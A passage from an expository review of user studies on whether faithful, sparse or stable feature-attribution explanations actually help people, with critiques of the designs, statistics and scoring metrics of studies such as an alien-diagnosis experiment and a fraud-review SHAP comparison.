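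The task also determines whether people need the explanation. To predict a linear model's output, a person has to use every weight, so each extra feature adds a multiplication and a chance of error. Using simulated users, Nofshin and colleagues found that a limit on such mental arithmetic can change which kind of explanation works best. People can estimate a price or choose a model without using the explanation, and many do. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), most participants did not read every explanation in detail. Their first choices were about equally accurate whether they took less than two seconds (65.4%) or more than twenty (64.6%).

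Finally, results from experiments with rules apply to attributions only by analogy. Someone using a list of rules looks for the few lines that match the case, and the other lines are a distraction. In an attribution, each bar accounts for part of the output, so an extra bar takes time to read but can also make the answer more accurate. *CoAX* (2026) tested simulated users who predicted a model's ratings of wine. As these users saw more features of each wine, their predictions got worse without explanations but better with attributions for those features. The simulated users are programs, so this is only a hypothesis about people, but it is a plausible reason why a limit based on experiments with rules might be too strict for a bar chart.

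## Does the property that helps depend on the task?

A rejected applicant planning her next step, an auditor looking for bias and a loan officer with two minutes per file probably need different things from an explanation. To find out which properties matter for each task, Nofshin and colleagues built explanations with chosen properties, since LIME and SHAP differ in too many ways at once for a comparison between them to show this. They used a program to predict which explanations would work best for each of three tasks, and tested the predictions on people. The property that helped differed between the tasks, but the groups were small, and the researchers had looked for situations in which differences were likely.

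### Four explanations of the same model

In a study presented at a 2024 ICML workshop, Nofshin and colleagues compared four kinds of attribution. The faithful kind has no restrictions. The sparse kind has only two nonzero attributions. The stable kind is the same for every input, so its Lipschitz ratio is 0, and the fourth kind is both sparse and stable. Within each restriction, the researchers looked for the most faithful explanation they could find, because otherwise an explanation of all zeros would have met the restrictions. They either derived it from the model's formula or generated random explanations and kept the most faithful one.

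Nofshin and colleagues also designed their own three models. They report finding early on that they needed models with trade-offs to see any differences. A linear model like the bank's has no trade-off between faithfulness and stability, because its gradient is perfectly faithful and never changes.

In the switching model, the output depends on one feature at a time, and another feature determines which one. An explanation can be sparse and faithful here, but it has to change whenever the model switches. The patchwork model has ten features and four sets of weights, and the value of the first feature determines which set applies. A faithful explanation of it is neither sparse nor stable. The wave model adds ripples to a straight trend:

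f(x) = Σ (5 sin(20xᵢ) + wᵢxᵢ), with trend weights wᵢ of 20, −1, −20 and 1

For the feature with a trend weight of 20, the slope at any point is 100 cos(20x) + 20, which varies between −80 and 120. A locally faithful explanation follows these changes in slope, while the stable explanation lists the trend weights.

### Predictions from a simulated user

The simulated user is a decision tree, a program that classifies cases using a series of yes-or-no questions. Nofshin and colleagues limited it to two questions per case because they assumed people would not work out anything more complicated in one session. They trained it on ten examples with the right answers and rounded its inputs to one significant figure, as a person might. For forward simulation, it also received the sum of each feature times its attribution.

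A second version of the tree represented people with little time or patience. It used only the two largest attributions when calculating the sum. One of the screens that the researchers later showed to human participants illustrates why this could matter. It describes an alien that is either healthy or sick:

| | Core temperature | Glow | Antenna length | Hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 90 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
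| Attribution | −0.13 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Product | −11.7 | −40 | 12 | 50 |

The products add up to 10.3, and a total above zero means the alien is healthy. Someone who used only the two largest attributions, for glow and antenna length, would get −28 and call the alien sick. A sparse explanation of the same rule has only two attributions, −1 for glow and 0.5 for hearing. The sum is 10, so two multiplications are enough to get the right answer.

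Three tasks, three models and two versions of the tree make 18 combinations. The four explanations produced clearly different results in ten of them. In the other eight they did not, so even models designed for trade-offs often made no clear difference. For example, the wave model always uses every feature, so the answer to the forbidden-feature task is always yes and any explanation is sufficient.

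Nofshin and colleagues chose four combinations to test with people and made 17 predictions about which explanation would beat which:

| Task | Model | Prediction | Differences predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden feature | Patchwork | Faithful is best | 3 |
| Counterfactual simulation | Wave | Stable is best, then sparse and stable | 5 |
| Forward simulation | Switching | Faithful and sparse both beat the two stable kinds | 4 |
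| Forward simulation under time pressure | Switching | Sparse is best, then faithful | 5 |

The first three rows were chosen so that each task would highlight a different property, which partly explains the neat pattern in the table. Each task also has its own model, so the human experiment alone cannot separate the effect of the task from that of the model.

### Alien medicine

The team recruited 287 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and kept the 156 who passed questions about the instructions. Each person did one task with one kind of explanation, which left 7 to 13 people in each of the 16 groups, with a median of 10.

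Participants treated aliens, as in the experiment by Lage and colleagues. In forward simulation, they diagnosed an alien as healthy or sick. In counterfactual simulation, they judged whether changing one measurement would raise or lower an alien's risk score. In the forbidden-feature task, they decided whether a doctor had illegally used the alien's glow in a diagnosis. The attributions appeared as advice from an "alien researcher", and the instructions never mentioned AI. Everyone studied ten solved cases, wrote down a strategy and answered 30 questions. Those under time pressure saw a countdown for the whole session and a suggested time for each alien (13 seconds on one screen).

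The forbidden-feature task gave the clearest result: people with faithful explanations did significantly better than each of the other three groups. They also beat the simulated user, because they checked for an attribution of exactly zero. The simulated user's decision tree had settled on a higher cutoff and missed small attributions. The sparse explanations kept only the two largest attributions, so they often showed a zero for glow when the doctor had used it. One participant noticed this in the solved cases and wrote that the advice couldn't be relied on. A real auditor might not notice, because she has no solved cases to check against.

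In counterfactual simulation, people given stable explanations did significantly better than people given sparse ones, but not significantly better than people given faithful ones. In forward simulation without time pressure, people did better with faithful explanations than with explanations that were both sparse and stable. Most of the other predicted differences were too small to be significant. Overall, the results confirmed 7 of the 17 predictions, and the researchers found no case where people did better with the explanation predicted to be worse.

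Nofshin and colleagues then looked only at the better-performing half of each group. The results for these people matched 13 of the 17 predictions, including all five for counterfactual simulation.

### What happened under time pressure?

The study is weak evidence that sparse attributions help people in a hurry, though the idea is plausible and the study is sometimes the only direct evidence offered for it. In the paper's table of results, none of the five predicted differences under time pressure was significant in the full sample, but the text reports that faithful explanations did worse than sparse ones (p < 0.01).

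The text is probably describing the half of participants who scored better. In the other three conditions, their results confirmed ten predictions if only the significant differences count. For the total to be 13, their results must also have confirmed three of the five predictions under time pressure. That matches the text, in which sparse explanations come first but faithful ones do no better than the two stable kinds. If the text does describe this half, the evidence that sparsity helps comes from groups of about five people, chosen because they had scored well.

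Nofshin and colleagues suggest that time pressure may explain why earlier studies disagreed about the value of short explanations. The hypothesis is reasonable, but their experiment does little to confirm it. The switching model used only one feature at a time, so its sparse explanations also contained everything a reader needed to get the right answer. A hurried loan officer whose model uses eight features would have to give up some accuracy to get a shorter list.

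### Was it stability that helped?

The stable explanations did best at counterfactual simulation even though they described the model much less accurately around each input. The table gives the error of each kind of explanation. For the first two tasks, the error is the share of inputs for which adding up the products gives the wrong class. For counterfactual simulation, it is the average squared error for inputs close to the original.

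| | Faithful | Sparse | Stable | Sparse and stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | 7% | 4% | 34% | 40% |
| Forbidden feature | 5% | 45% | 43% | 41% |
| Counterfactual simulation | 3.3 | 23.9 | 23.7 | 23.9 |

These errors account for much of the result. In forward simulation, a person given a stable explanation would be wrong about a third of the time even with perfect arithmetic. In the forbidden-feature task, a stable explanation gives glow the same attribution in every case, so it cannot help anyone tell whether the doctor used glow. Both findings show that a restriction can make an explanation less faithful, but they provide little evidence about whether stability or sparsity is worth having in an explanation that is already faithful.

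Counterfactual simulation only appears to be an exception, because its questions involve much larger changes than those used to measure the error. On one screen, an alien's core temperature falls by 15. If the screen uses the model's own units, the trend lowers the risk score by 300, and the ripple can change it by at most 10. Even for a feature with a trend weight of 1, the trend would contribute 15, which is still more than the ripple can, so the sign of the trend weight always gives the right answer. The exact slope at the starting point is unreliable, because for a feature with a trend weight of 20 it has the wrong sign at about 44% of points.

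So the stable explanation was more faithful over the distance in the question. In their appendix, Nofshin and colleagues also describe the more "globally" faithful explanations of this model as the robust ones. The size of the change matters here, as it did with SmoothGrad and the lender who looks at the higher of two incomes. If the alien's temperature had changed by 0.01, the local explanation would usually have been right, and the trend weights would often have been wrong.

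The participants' written strategies suggest another reason for the result. Many people with stable explanations did well at counterfactual simulation without using the explanations. They learned from the solved cases that, for example, a faster pulse lowered the risk score. Nofshin and colleagues think that an explanation that never changes may be easier to ignore, which leaves people free to study the examples. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether the stable explanations helped participants or the others hindered them.

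The simulated user has a similar problem. According to the paper, it received the measurements, the change, the attributions and the original score for this task. A decision tree can only split on numbers that vary between cases, so a constant explanation should not help it. The tree should therefore have done equally well with both constant kinds, but it did slightly better with the one that was not sparse. Perhaps the simulated user also used some combination of inputs, such as the attribution multiplied by the change.

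### How far do the results go?

With about ten people in a group, an experiment can detect only large differences. The study's main hypothesis allowed for this by predicting that if the tree did better with one explanation than another, people would either do better with it too or show no clear difference. Only a reversal would have counted against the hypothesis, and the tests were one-sided, so they tested only for differences in the predicted direction. Ten of the 17 predictions were not confirmed, but those results did not contradict the hypothesis.

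Comparing only the better-scoring half of each group produces more confirmations, but it gives a poor estimate of what a typical reader gains from an explanation. It is a fair estimate of what the explanation makes possible for someone who understands it. Suppose five people in a group of ten find the right strategy and score 30, while the other five guess and score 15. In a second group, nobody finds a strategy and everyone scores 15. The group averages are 22.5 and 15, a gap of 7.5, while the gap between the better halves is 15. Nofshin and colleagues did see scores cluster near 30 and near 15 in one condition. The better half contains about 78 of the 287 people they recruited.

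The selection also makes chance differences look more convincing, because it removes much of the variation within each group. If the scores are normally distributed and the explanations have no effect, comparing the better halves of two large groups gives a nominal p-value below 0.01 about 4% of the time instead of 1%.

The choice of test questions had a smaller effect. Ten of the 30 questions in each condition favoured the prediction, because the simulated user had answered them correctly with the supposedly best explanation. But it had answered another ten wrongly with that explanation, and it had done equally well on the remaining ten with every kind of explanation. This mixture is a sensible precaution against a bad simulation, but it means the scores don't estimate how well people would do on ordinary cases.

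A more basic difficulty is that many participants never used the explanations as intended. By the published counts, at most 36 of the 156 described a strategy that the researchers considered a reasonable use of the attributions. Four people in the forbidden-feature task compared glow's attribution with the others instead of checking whether it was zero. Sixteen invented rules from the solved cases, such as a limit on glow for aliens with a high temperature. More people found reasonable strategies when they had the explanation suited to their task, but a few minutes of instruction might have helped more than any of the properties.

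The study shows that a property can matter a great deal, at least when someone designs the model to make it matter. The forbidden-feature result is convincing because it is large and has an obvious cause. But the study doesn't show how often real models force such a choice. Many change more smoothly than the patchwork model, and real explanation methods produce explanations somewhere between the extremes. In this experiment, the stable explanations had a Lipschitz ratio of exactly 0, while the faithful ones for the wave model averaged 272. The results don't show whether a method with a ratio of 100 would be better than one with 200.

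### What people say they want

A survey can cover far more uses than an experiment, but it measures opinions. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), Liao, Zhang and colleagues asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 people with investing experience to rate 12 qualities of an explanation from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). The experts rated the qualities for six uses. The investors rated them for only five, because few investors would ever do the sixth, improving the model.

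The survey defined stability as staying consistent for similar cases. Its closest equivalent to sparsity was compactness, which meant giving only necessary information without overwhelming the reader. The table shows the average ratings.

| Use | Faithfulness | Stability | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving the model (experts only) | 4.6 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Assessing what the system can do | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
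| Making a decision with its help | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Adjusting how it behaves | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Learning about the subject | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Auditing the model | 4.7 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

Some of this agrees with the alien experiment. Faithfulness has its highest rating for auditing, where compactness has its lowest. One expert wanted stability when adjusting a system, because a new instruction should carry over to similar cases. This is much like wanting an explanation that works for larger changes. But the ratings for stability differ by only about 0.4 points between uses. Stability ranks first among the 12 qualities for learning about a subject and seventh for making a decision, mostly because the ratings of the other qualities change.

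It is surprising that the experts rated stability highly for improving a model. As Ye and Farnia pointed out, an engineer who wants to know why a network made a particular mistake may need an explanation that changes as abruptly as the network does. The experts may have been thinking of unwanted variation from random sampling. The survey's wording covers both kinds of change, so the ratings do not distinguish between them.

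The wording may also have lowered compactness's score. Respondents rated ease of understanding at 4.0 on average, against 3.2 for compactness, and Liao and colleagues suggest that ease of understanding may better capture what people want. Respondents also didn't have to give up one quality to get another, whereas a designer has to choose between a short explanation and a complete one. Ratings also differed between the two groups. For assessing what a system can do, experts rated compactness at 4.0 and investors at 3.1.

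Liao and colleagues warn that their samples were small and that opinions may not match behaviour. The survey is more useful as a list of hypotheses than as a set of weights for ranking methods, although they propose both uses. People rated conveying the model's uncertainty and disclosing the explanation's own limits higher than stability, but hardly any of the usual scores measure either quality.

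### Trust in models that disagree

The importance of consistent explanations also depends on who uses them. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, Swamy (2025) interviewed 15 experts in learning science after five pilot interviews. The experts rated the importance of consistency at 3.7 out of 5 for a tutor with one student, 4.5 for a teacher with a class of 30, and 4.8 for a school principal deciding how to use resources. Across the three roles, though, they rated consistency only 0.1 points above the other qualities they considered.

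The experts then read about three students whom two teaching assistants had assessed. The assistants agreed on the prediction for the first two students, but their reasons differed slightly for the first and completely for the second. For the third, they disagreed on the prediction as well. The experts also judged three such cases in which two models with the same design and accuracy (96.65%) made the assessments.

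Their trust in the teaching assistants stayed about the same across all three students. Their trust in the models fell as the disagreement grew, with a large drop for the second student. Three of the 15 could not imagine that two models with the same design would agree on a prediction for different reasons. The thesis shows that this does happen. When Swamy retrained a model with different random starting values, the importance of the features changed considerably, while rerunning the explanation method on a fixed model changed it much less.

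These interviews concern consistency between models. They did not involve small changes to a student's record, so they do not test the kind of stability that a Lipschitz ratio measures. A teacher who uses one model and looks at each student once would not see the disagreement. The second student's case also changed two things at once, because the two models' reasons differed and one model's reasons were easier to act on.

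Lower trust can also be justified. If two equally accurate models have unrelated explanations for the same prediction, a teacher is right to hesitate before basing an intervention on either. Making the explanations more alike would restore her trust, but it would help the student only if the shared reasons were also true of the student. In the interviews, the experts said which sources they trusted and which reasons they would act on, but the cases had no right answers to compare these choices with.

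### Showing or hiding uncertainty

One solution to an unstable attribution is to tell the reader that it is unstable. *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) came closest to testing this. Participants played a quality inspector who accepts or rejects wines with the help of a model that predicts a score from five chemical properties. The measurements of two of these, alcohol and vinegar taint, were uncertain. All the wines were borderline, with predicted scores within ten points of the cutoff.

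Each participant used two of five versions of the display, assigned at random, for 15 wines each. The first version showed ordinary attributions. The second added a range for each one, indicating how far it might move if the measurement was slightly off. The third reduced the attributions of the uncertain properties and shifted some of the weight to the others. In one example, it lowered the attribution for alcohol from 2.5 to 1.3. The fourth did this and also showed the remaining uncertainty. The fifth showed no attributions.

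Among the 131 people analyzed, those who saw the ranges took 18.3 seconds per wine, compared with 15.3 for ordinary attributions, and made no better decisions. With reduced attributions and no ranges, people made 13.9 correct decisions out of 15 instead of 12.6, without taking significantly longer. They also trusted the system more and found it more helpful.

Interviews with 12 other people help explain why the ranges did not improve decisions. One woman expected a low level of vinegar taint to count in a wine's favour, but its attribution was −0.1. Because the range was plus or minus 1.0, she assumed the true value was positive and raised her estimate of the wine's score by a full point. Others looked only at the worst case and became more cautious. A range allows both responses, and neither has much to do with how the model works.

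The benefit of reducing the attributions is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues chose only wines that the model had placed on the right side of the cutoff, so anything that encouraged people to follow the model would have improved their decisions. The altered version also changed the overall score shown and gave it a smaller uncertainty, and people tended to follow the new score. With a model that was sometimes wrong, reducing the attributions could have led people to trust it more and make more mistakes.

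The method resembles smoothing because it makes an explanation less sensitive to small changes in certain inputs. But Wang and colleagues distinguish their aim from that of work on robust explanations. They reduced the weight of properties that the winery could not measure well, whereas a stability score penalises any change in an attribution, even if every measurement is exact. To test stability itself, an experimenter would have to show everyone the same model predictions and vary only how much the attributions change between very similar wines.

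## Do scores predict how well explanations serve their users?

Experiments like the one with the alien patients use explanations built to have a chosen property. A simpler test is to score ordinary explanations, show them to people, and check whether the ones with better scores lead to better results. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) proposes a sparsity score for image explanations, concedes that nobody has shown that the score matters to users, and calls for tests like this. Such studies have so far mostly found weak relationships between scores and results, or none.

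User studies differ in whether they measure if people like an explanation, feel more confident after seeing it, understand the model better, or make more correct decisions. A loan officer can find a chart clear, feel confident and still lend to the wrong applicant. Most of the evidence concerns liking and confidence, which are the easiest to measure.

### Eight versions of SHAP

The most direct test comes from Feedzai, a fraud-detection software company, and the University of Porto. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) asked 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts, to review cases from five datasets covering card payments, two kinds of credit, personal income and risks in pregnancy. Reviewers saw the model's risk score for each case and, except in some cases included for comparison, an explanation. They chose "risk" or "no risk", then rated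 their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and the explanation as clear or confusing. The study collected 3,735 reviews.

The explanations were eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in the features the calculation treats as unknown. The researchers trained the same kind of neural network to produce the attributions for every version, so that differences in software and sampling noise would not affect the comparison.

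| Values for unknown features | Sparsity rank | Stability rank | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| The average | 4.4 | 5.2 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Random, within a fixed range (uniform) | 5.3 | 2.8 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Taken together from a real case (marginal) | 4.4 | 3.7 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Each drawn separately from real cases (joint-marginal) | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
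| From cases that resemble this one (conditional) | 5.7 | 4.7 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| From altered cases with a chosen output (counterfactual) | 5.2 | 5.2 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| From cases with outputs in a chosen range (filtered conditional) | 2.2 | 6.8 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

The ranks are averages over the datasets and two kinds of model, and 1 is best. The last three columns are odds ratios. The ratios for clarity compare each version with the average explanation, while those for confidence and accuracy compare it with no explanation. If reviewers called the average explanation clear 70% of the time, an odds ratio of 0.68 would mean they called that version clear 61% of the time, and a ratio of 1.52 would mean 78%.

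Reviewers found both the sparsest version, filtered conditional, and the most stable version, uniform, more confusing than average. The clearest version, joint-marginal, ranked fifth for sparsity and second for stability. The versions that did best on two faithfulness tests were also more confusing than average. The first test removes features in order of importance and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. The version that fills in zeros did best on this test, but reviewers found it the least clear of all. Filtered conditional did best on the second test, which is similar but adds the features back.

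No version reliably changed the accuracy of decisions, but a moderate effect is still possible. The 95% interval for the joint-marginal version's odds ratio runs from about 0.81 to 1.74. If people made 80% of decisions correctly without an explanation, that range would mean between 76% and 87% correct with one.

Confidence did increase, with all eight estimates above 1 and the largest effects for the conditional and counterfactual versions. The neural networks also reproduced these two versions worst. They picked the same top feature as a more careful calculation only 63% of the time for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual one, compared with 90% for the version that fills in zeros. People were therefore most confident with the explanations most likely to name the wrong top feature, as judged by each version's own definition.

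Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, which means relying on a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a reason to worry about automation bias, but measuring it directly would require checking whether explanations made reviewers agree more often with the model's mistakes.

### Did sparse explanations lower confidence?

The table compares whole versions, which differ in much more than sparsity and stability. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues therefore also ran a regression on the individual reviews. They used the scores of the explanation each reviewer saw to predict whether she called it clear and how confident she was, controlling for the model's uncertainty, the size of its error and the reviewer's experience. They report that none of the usual scores was positively associated with clarity or confidence, and that sparsity was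 negatively associated with confidence.

The researchers may have interpreted the sparsity result backwards. The score is the L1/L2 ratio, which falls as an explanation gets sparser. If they put the ratio itself into the regression, a negative coefficient means that people were more confident when the explanation was sparse, which is the opposite of their conclusion. Their conclusion would be right if they had reversed the ratio first, but the paper does not report that they did. The stability result may have the same problem, because lower scores mean more stable explanations.

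The comparison of versions is inconclusive. The densest version, conditional, raised confidence most, but the rank correlation between sparsity and confidence across all eight versions is only −0.16. The correlation between sparsity and clarity is −0.60, which suggests that sparser versions were less clear, but eight unrelated pairs of numbers would give a correlation at least that strong about 12% of the time. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues have released the review data, so somebody could check the sign. The sign matters less for choosing an explanation than it might seem, because no version reliably improved accuracy, and extra confidence without better decisions is hardly a benefit.

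The regression also leaves out accuracy, the most important outcome, and relates the scores only to clarity and confidence. The only evidence that the scores fail to predict good decisions therefore comes from comparing the eight versions.

### What the reviewers could see

Every screen in the Feedzai study showed the four features with the largest attributions, so a sparse explanation was no shorter to read than any other. It had one long bar and three short ones instead of four bars of similar length. The study tested the effect of how concentrated the weight was. It did not test whether people do better with two bars than with ten.

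Sometimes even a large difference in the score was invisible to the reviewer. The card-payment data had 54 features. Suppose the attributions for one payment are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the rest are zero. A second payment has the same top four, but half of the other 50 features have attributions of 0.02 and half have −0.02. These small attributions cancel out, so the model's output can be the same for both payments. The reviewer would see the same four bars for each, although the L1/L2 ratio is 1.83 for the first explanation and 3.54 for the second.

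Stability was even harder to notice, because readers can see it only by comparing similar cases. Reviewers had to finish each case before moving to the next and could not go back, and each person saw several of the eight versions. An unstable method could have given them misleading reasons for a particular case, but they had no way to see that its reasons were inconsistent across similar cases. The study is therefore a weak test of the argument that similar applicants should get similar reasons.

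### Heatmaps and the boxes around objects

An earlier study, *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), found a similar gap between scores and results for images. Participants saw a picture, a classifier's label for it and the classifier's confidence, and had to decide whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap from one of two attribution methods, Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the label. Others saw a heatmap of the most eye-catching object, made by a program that did not use the classifier. Another group saw three similar pictures from the training data.

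The main experiment had 320 participants, with at least 30 for each kind of help. Each participant judged 30 test pictures. A third of the pictures had a correct label, a third had a wrong one, and a third had a wrong one because the researchers had altered the pictures to fool the classifier. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| Help in addition to the picture and label | Everyday objects (ImageNet) | Dog breeds |
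|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Confidence and eye-catching object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and three similar pictures | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, people's accuracy did not differ significantly among the three heatmaps, although one of them contained no information about the classifier. With the dog breeds, people who saw Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than people who saw no explanation. Heatmaps looked more useful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the manipulated pictures and weighted the others to match the original ImageNet collection. People with a heatmap then got up to 88.8% right, compared with 84.8% for people who saw only the classifier's confidence. But the group whose heatmap marked the eye-catching object also improved, so explaining the classifier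 may have contributed little.

The researchers then checked whether three popular scores predicted people's accuracy. Each score compares the heatmap with a box a person drew around the object. One checks whether the brightest point falls inside the box, and the other two measure how much the bright region and the box overlap. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations with accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22. For the other three combinations of method and dataset, they were between −0.12 and 0.07. A correlation of 0.22 means the score accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

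These scores measure neither stability nor sparsity, so the study is evidence about computed scores in general. It may also understate the correlations, because some pictures had only two judges for a given heatmap, and their measured accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If true accuracies averaged 80%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and two people judged each picture, a true correlation of 0.44 would show up as about 0.22. The correlations also used only pictures with correct labels, so they show only whether heatmaps with good scores helped people accept right answers, not catch wrong ones.

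For text, too, attribution methods that do well on computed scores often fail to pick out the words that people mark as evidence, according to Sarpong and Commey. This mismatch with human reasoning is not necessarily a fault in the explanation, since the model may have relied on different words.

### Ratings of counterfactual explanations

For counterfactual explanations, sparsity has another meaning, the number of features that have to change. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) computed seven scores for 85 explanations about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. 167 participants rated the explanations on five qualities, including whether they were understandable, detailed enough and satisfying.

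Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the average rating (0.31). This score measures whether the suggested change puts a case close to real examples of the new class. The other six scores, including sparsity, had correlations between -0.1 and 0.1.

The overall figure for sparsity obscures differences between the datasets. For mushrooms, the number of changes correlated clearly and negatively with several ratings. For obesity, most correlations were positive, and for heart disease, none were significant. Pooling such results can make a score look irrelevant when it has opposite effects in different settings.

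Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer changes for mushrooms, but the sign of this result is also doubtful. Participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so low numbers mean approval. If the researchers used these numbers without reversing them, the negative correlation means that people preferred explanations with more changes. They do not mention reversing the scale, and their average ratings appear to use the original one. Understandability has the lowest average, 1.87, which would make it the explanations' worst quality if high numbers were good. A preference for more changes would also fit the studies by Förster and colleagues, in which people rated two or three changes above one.

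With only 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, the study by Liedeker and colleagues could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. They argue that a score with a weaker correlation would be of little practical use. This is reasonable if the score is meant to replace a user study, but a designer might still want to know about a property with a modest benefit. The study also tested 126 correlations, across seven scores, six ratings and three datasets, and about six of them would be significant by chance.

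Combining the scores did not help. The researchers used several kinds of model to predict the ratings from all 127 possible combinations of scores. On average, the predictions were worse than guessing the mean rating every time, which is not surprising when a model has so few explanations to learn from. The participants also made no decisions with the explanations, so even perfect predictions would only have shown which explanations people liked.

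### Training a score on people's ratings

If the usual formulas predict people's ratings poorly, a program might learn to predict them directly. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) built the PASTA benchmark for this purpose in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*. They had 24 people rate about 21,000 explanations of image classifications. Each explanation came with six questions, and five people answered each question. They then trained a neural network to predict the most common answers.

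The questions included whether an explanation matched how the viewer would have explained the prediction, whether it was easy to understand, and how much it changed after a small alteration to the picture. On the first question, the best version of the network had a correlation of 0.50 with people's ratings. The same version reached only 0.25 for ease of understanding and 0.21 for the amount of change. A single human rater's correlations were 0.84, 0.72 and 0.85, though these are probably too high, since the rater's own answer was one of the five that determined the most common one. The network's figure for the amount of change may be low because, as described in the paper, it receives only one explanation and must estimate how much the heatmap would change without the altered picture or its explanation.

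The network does best on the question about the viewer's own reasoning, but ratings on that question can penalise faithful heatmaps. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a heatmap that highlights the water is faithful and useful, but a viewer who would have pointed to the boat will rate it low. A score trained on those ratings favours a heatmap that highlights the boat and hides the classifier's reliance on water.

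Kazmierczak and colleagues used the PASTA score to adjust an explanation method. A small adjustment made the highlighted regions slightly more precise, but optimising for the score alone produced heatmaps that highlighted irrelevant areas and missed relevant ones. They also found that the score favours large heatmaps, whereas a sparsity score favours small ones. They say that optimising only for human preference may not give useful explanations, and they recommend using the score alongside faithfulness measures.

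Such a score is also hard to transfer to another kind of data. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, collected ratings of 1,050 SHAP explanations for a model that estimates the chance of scoring from a shot in football. They adapted PASTA to these explanations and trained it on the new ratings. Given one explanation that people had rated as good and one rated as bad, it would score the good one higher 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Their own program, which also used measures of faithfulness and stability, would do so 64% of the time. The 53% is a weak result for PASTA's general approach, but it doesn't test the original, because the adapted version lacked the part that processes images. The 64% isn't evidence that the stability measures helped, because the program used several kinds of information at once.

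### Equally satisfied, but worse at chess

Predicting ratings is useful only if people give higher ratings to the explanations that help them. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested this with chess puzzles. People practised with a program that recommended the right move after each mistake. One group received no explanations, another received empty ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third received useful ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then solved new puzzles without help.

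The researchers scored each puzzle by the number of moves and the time it took. The average test score was 0.129 after useful explanations and 0.102 after empty ones, a significant difference. For someone who solves a puzzle in the minimum of two moves, those scores correspond to about 30 and 48 seconds. But the two groups did not differ significantly in their reported satisfaction or in how well they thought the program had explained its moves, so a survey alone would not have shown the benefit.

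Shymanski and colleagues go further in their abstract, saying that most explanations raise satisfaction, whatever their quality. The results don't support this, because people given empty explanations were not significantly more satisfied than people given none. People given useful explanations also did not score significantly better on the test than people given none. They suggest that reading the messages may have annoyed people, since the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

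The difference in test scores also calls for some caution. The researchers excluded 163 of the 371 puzzle attempts because they were unfinished, took more than five minutes or involved more than ten mistakes. If some kinds of explanation made people more likely to give up, these exclusions would distort the comparison. About 30 people per group answered the survey, so the study could also have missed a moderate difference in satisfaction. It still shows why satisfaction and learning should be measured separately.

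### What a weak correlation can mean

A property may fail to predict results because it is useless to readers. This is the natural interpretation when people had to use the explanations, the explanations differed noticeably in the property, and the experiment measured the results precisely. No study in this section meets all three conditions for stability or sparsity, so a failure to predict results could have other causes.

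The formulas may measure sparsity and stability poorly. A better L1/L2 ratio doesn't help a reader who wants a short explanation if the screen always shows four bars. The stability score in the Feedzai study, like relative output stability, penalises a correct explanation for changing when the output stays the same. So a weak correlation with this score would not show that readers are indifferent to explanations that change for no good reason.

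The explanations may also be too similar to show a strong correlation. If a score has a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy over a wide range of explanations, the correlation drops to about 0.19 among explanations that vary only a third as much. Nguyen and colleagues dropped plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because the heatmaps were too noisy to be useful. This was sensible, but it left the worst explanations out of the correlations. A score can be useful for rejecting terrible explanations even if it can't rank the decent ones.

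It is also possible that no explanation could improve performance on the task. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the evidence that explanations help users at all as mixed. In the Feedzai study, model error had the strongest influence on people's accuracy (odds ratio 0.19), and people were much more likely to be wrong when the model was. A reviewer who sees a risk score of 0.95 may well choose "risk" whatever the attribution bars below it show. If the explanations don't affect decisions, no score for them can predict which decisions will be correct.

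A strong correlation between sparsity and good decisions can also mislead. Suppose some of the payments a fraud model flags have one obvious warning sign, such as a stolen card. The explanations for these cases will be sparse, and reviewers will be confident and correct, but only because the cases are easy. Sparsity would then predict good decisions without contributing to them. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues controlled for the model's uncertainty and error in their regression, but a case can be easy for a person and difficult for the model, or the reverse.

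## Can the scores be checked without human participants?

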